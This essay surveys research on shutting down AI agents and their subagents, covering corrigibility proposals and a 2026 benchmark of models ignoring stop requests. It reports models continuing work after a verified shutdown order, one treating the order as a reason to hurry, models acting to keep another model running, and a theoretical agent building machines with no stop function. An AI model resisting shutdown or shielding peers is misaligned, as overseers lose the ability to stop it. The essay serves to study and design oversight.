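Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues pointed out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that even the meaning of "shut down" becomes unclear once an agent acts in the physical world. For example, if an agent that has begun to construct a building immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it started, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. An operator who wants a clean stop therefore has to allow some further action and specify in advance which actions count as cleaning up.

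The firm could require the copier to finish its current batch if that takes less than 20 seconds, undo it otherwise, and in either case write down the number of the last complete batch. A subagent can do this well only if it cooperates, because the firm's software can end the program but can't identify which records the copier had doubts about.

### Whether models stop when asked

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent test. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and observed how a model responded. The recordings came from 50 software repair tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 50 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and 50 real conversations between developers and coding agents (SWE-chat). The study used seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

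The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the surrounding software to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's signature. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or carried on working. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on the repair tasks, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on the developer conversations.

An earlier set of runs had no signature and no way to check one. In a further test, the researchers planted stop requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. The correct response was to ignore these requests. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

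| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

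The obligation covers only requests from $P$, so a subagent that ignores a forged request does not breach it. Signing requests lets the subagent tell the difference. Without signatures, a model that stops readily for $P$ also tends to stop for requests from anyone else. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests, but it also ignored 23% of the genuine ones. When it could check a signature, it stopped for every genuine request. The comparison is approximate because the unsigned runs tested each task and wording at only one position.

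In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the software had told the model that the signed shutdown request was genuine. Some models gave finishing or submitting their work first as the reason. Kimi K3 received a warning that the token budget was nearly used up, along with an order to stop, and treated the warning as a reason to hurry. In the two benchmarks, most non-compliant responses contained no refusal, and the model just issued its next command. An operator who watches only for refusals would miss most of these cases.

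The wording and timing of the request also mattered, though not consistently. Qwen failed to stop in 18.2% of the developer conversations when the request was a plain "stop now", and Kimi failed in 7.4% when the request mentioned a production failure. A notice that the task had been cancelled produced the lowest overall rate of non-compliance in all three settings. On the repair tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% when the request came early in the recording to 1.2% when it came near the end, partly because more models replied that they were nearly finished. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it treated late requests as suspicious less often.

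The chance that at least one agent fails to stop grows with the number of agents. If each of 20 subagents independently fails to stop 0.3% of the time, as GPT-5.6-Sol did on the command-line tasks, the chance that at least one continues is about 6%. At Qwen's 11.7%, it is about 92%. Real failures are probably not independent, since subagents that run on the same model and receive the same wording may all fail together.

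The tests probably make models look somewhat better than they are in real use. Two judge models rated the benchmark recordings as very likely to be tests, with average scores above 0.9 out of 1, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The developer conversations scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for real use. Biyani and colleagues also blocked the models' commands, so the tests show how each model replied but not whether a program ended. The researchers did not test whether an agent tries to influence the decision to stop it, or how agents behave when they pursue goals that nobody gave them.

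None of these tests involved a parent that has to stop its own subagent. Other evidence suggests that operators should not rely on the parent to do this. Fortune (2026) reported on a study from two University of California campuses in which all seven models tested acted to keep another model running when their task would have led to its shutdown. If ordinary software sends the stop request from the register, the request does not depend on a model's decision.

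### Agents designed to accept shutdown

Another line of research tries to build agents that have no reason to resist being shut down. Soares and colleagues called an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or turn it off, and they listed five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button. It should not try to prevent the press or to cause it. Any subagents it builds must also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

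They tested a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four contributors, which makes the agent indifferent to the button. If someone presses it, the agent gets credit for shutting down plus a compensation that makes the total equal to what it expected to achieve otherwise. If $v_N$ is the value it expects from its normal goal when nobody presses the button, and $v_S$ the value of its shutdown behaviour when someone does, the compensation for an action $a$ is

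$$f(a) = v_N(a) - v_S(a)$$

The agent now gains nothing by protecting the shutdown button or by pressing it, but it also gains nothing by building subagents that stop. If it writes software for construction machines and a stop function takes a little extra time to add, it has a reason to leave the function out.

| | Machines with a stop function | Machines without one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
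| Shutdown behaviour, if someone presses it | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation, if someone presses it | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total, if someone presses it | 99 | 100 |

The agent prefers to build machines without a stop function, whether or not it expects anyone to press the shutdown button, because its compensation for being shut down covers even the damage from machines that keep running. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds however small the saving from leaving the function out and however large the damage. They did not find a design that met all five requirements. They also noted that "at all costs" is the wrong instruction, since an agent might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that everything it built could stop.

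Later work has narrowed the gap. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found the same failure with subagents in a simpler version of indifference and suggested changing how the compensation is calculated. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that an agent of a certain design does not build unstoppable subagents for its main task, although some other requirements depend on physical design measures. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) describes "causal indifference", under which an agent has no reason to influence the instruction but has a reason to prepare for it, and so to avoid building subagents that ignore it.

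*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the agent's single goal with five, in strict order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for a failure higher on the list. Every subagent receives the same five goals.

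Nayebi proved that the chance of a failure has an upper limit even if the agent has learned the goals imperfectly. The limit is the size of the errors multiplied by several factors, one of which grows quickly with the number of rounds $T$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much less each later round counts, that factor is

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{-T}}{1-\gamma^{-1}}$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ it is about 170 after 100 rounds and about 2.3 million after 1,000. The guarantee is therefore meaningful for short tasks, but for an agent that takes a thousand steps it is meaningful only if the errors are extremely small.

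It also depends on the subagents having the five goals. Nayebi proved that no general test can establish this for an arbitrary agent. The proof takes any computer program and describes an agent that misbehaves only if that program eventually finishes. A test that could always tell whether the agent will misbehave could also tell whether any program finishes, which computer scientists have known since the 1930s to be impossible. An operator could feasibly test a subagent over a limited number of steps, such as the length of a task, but not indefinitely.

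*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes the reverse, an agent whose goal is to be shut down. If the agent escaped and gained access to its off-switch, it would shut itself down. The known objection is that it might manipulate people into shutting it down, for example by threatening harm. Goldstein and Robinson consider this less serious than it sounds.

Some philosophers doubt that agents will resist shutdown as readily as this research assumes. The usual argument for expecting resistance is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying on can serve one of them while working against the rest. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something unpleasant it has found, but drops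 it when told to. The request changes what the dog prefers to do, and a duty triggered by a request works the same way. Thorstad also argues that designs meant to guarantee shutdown make agents considerably worse at their tasks, so an operator should know how large the danger is before accepting that loss.

### Whether a disposition to stop can replace enforcement

The case for relying on a subagent's willingness to stop is strongest where the operator cannot stop it directly. A willing subagent on another company's machine will stop when the message arrives, even though no protocol guarantees it. Unlike one that is forced to stop, it can also undo a half-finished batch, pass on what it has learned, and tell its own subagents to stop. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, when the models could check the signature, two of the seven failed to stop no more than 0.3% of the time in every setting.

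But an operator can only estimate a model's disposition to stop by testing it. Fable 5 always stopped in 3,000 tests on the command-line tasks, but even if those tests had been independent, its true failure rate could still be about one in a thousand. A good disposition also doesn't help if the subagent has crashed or the request got lost. A parent agent usually passes text to its subagents, not its training, so a parent that stops reliably can start a subagent on a different model that may not.

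Forced termination avoids these problems on the operator's own machines, because it works the same way whether a subagent is cooperative, confused or hostile. An operator can also rehearse it by starting a subagent with three known subagents and a scheduled job, ordering a stop, and looking for anything left over. Soares and colleagues agreed that one can simply stop and modify the AI systems of their time, but they were concerned with later systems capable enough to interfere with the stop. They considered it unwise to rely on blocking particular ways those systems might resist, because a smarter agent might find one that nobody had thought of. They compared this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread.

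That objection applies only when enforcement replaces a good disposition. An operator that has both should still not count them as independent safeguards. The register is complete only if no subagent starts anything outside it. A subagent that wants to continue has a reason to start something outside it, while a cooperative one might do so only by mistake, so enforcement is most reliable for cooperative subagents, which need it least. An operator can make enforcement less dependent on disposition by ensuring that subagents can start things only through the software that keeps the register, and by using credentials that expire.

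The task determines how much an operator should rely on stopping a subagent by force and how much on its disposition to shut down when asked. If a subagent reads documents in a container and reports back, the operator can end the container at any time and lose little, so the subagent's disposition hardly matters. A subagent that copies customer records between databases needs a tested disposition as well, because an abrupt stop leaves customers in two databases. An operator cannot forcibly stop outside agents that a subagent hires, so before letting a subagent hire them on its own initiative, the operator has to decide whether it could accept their running until their credentials expire.
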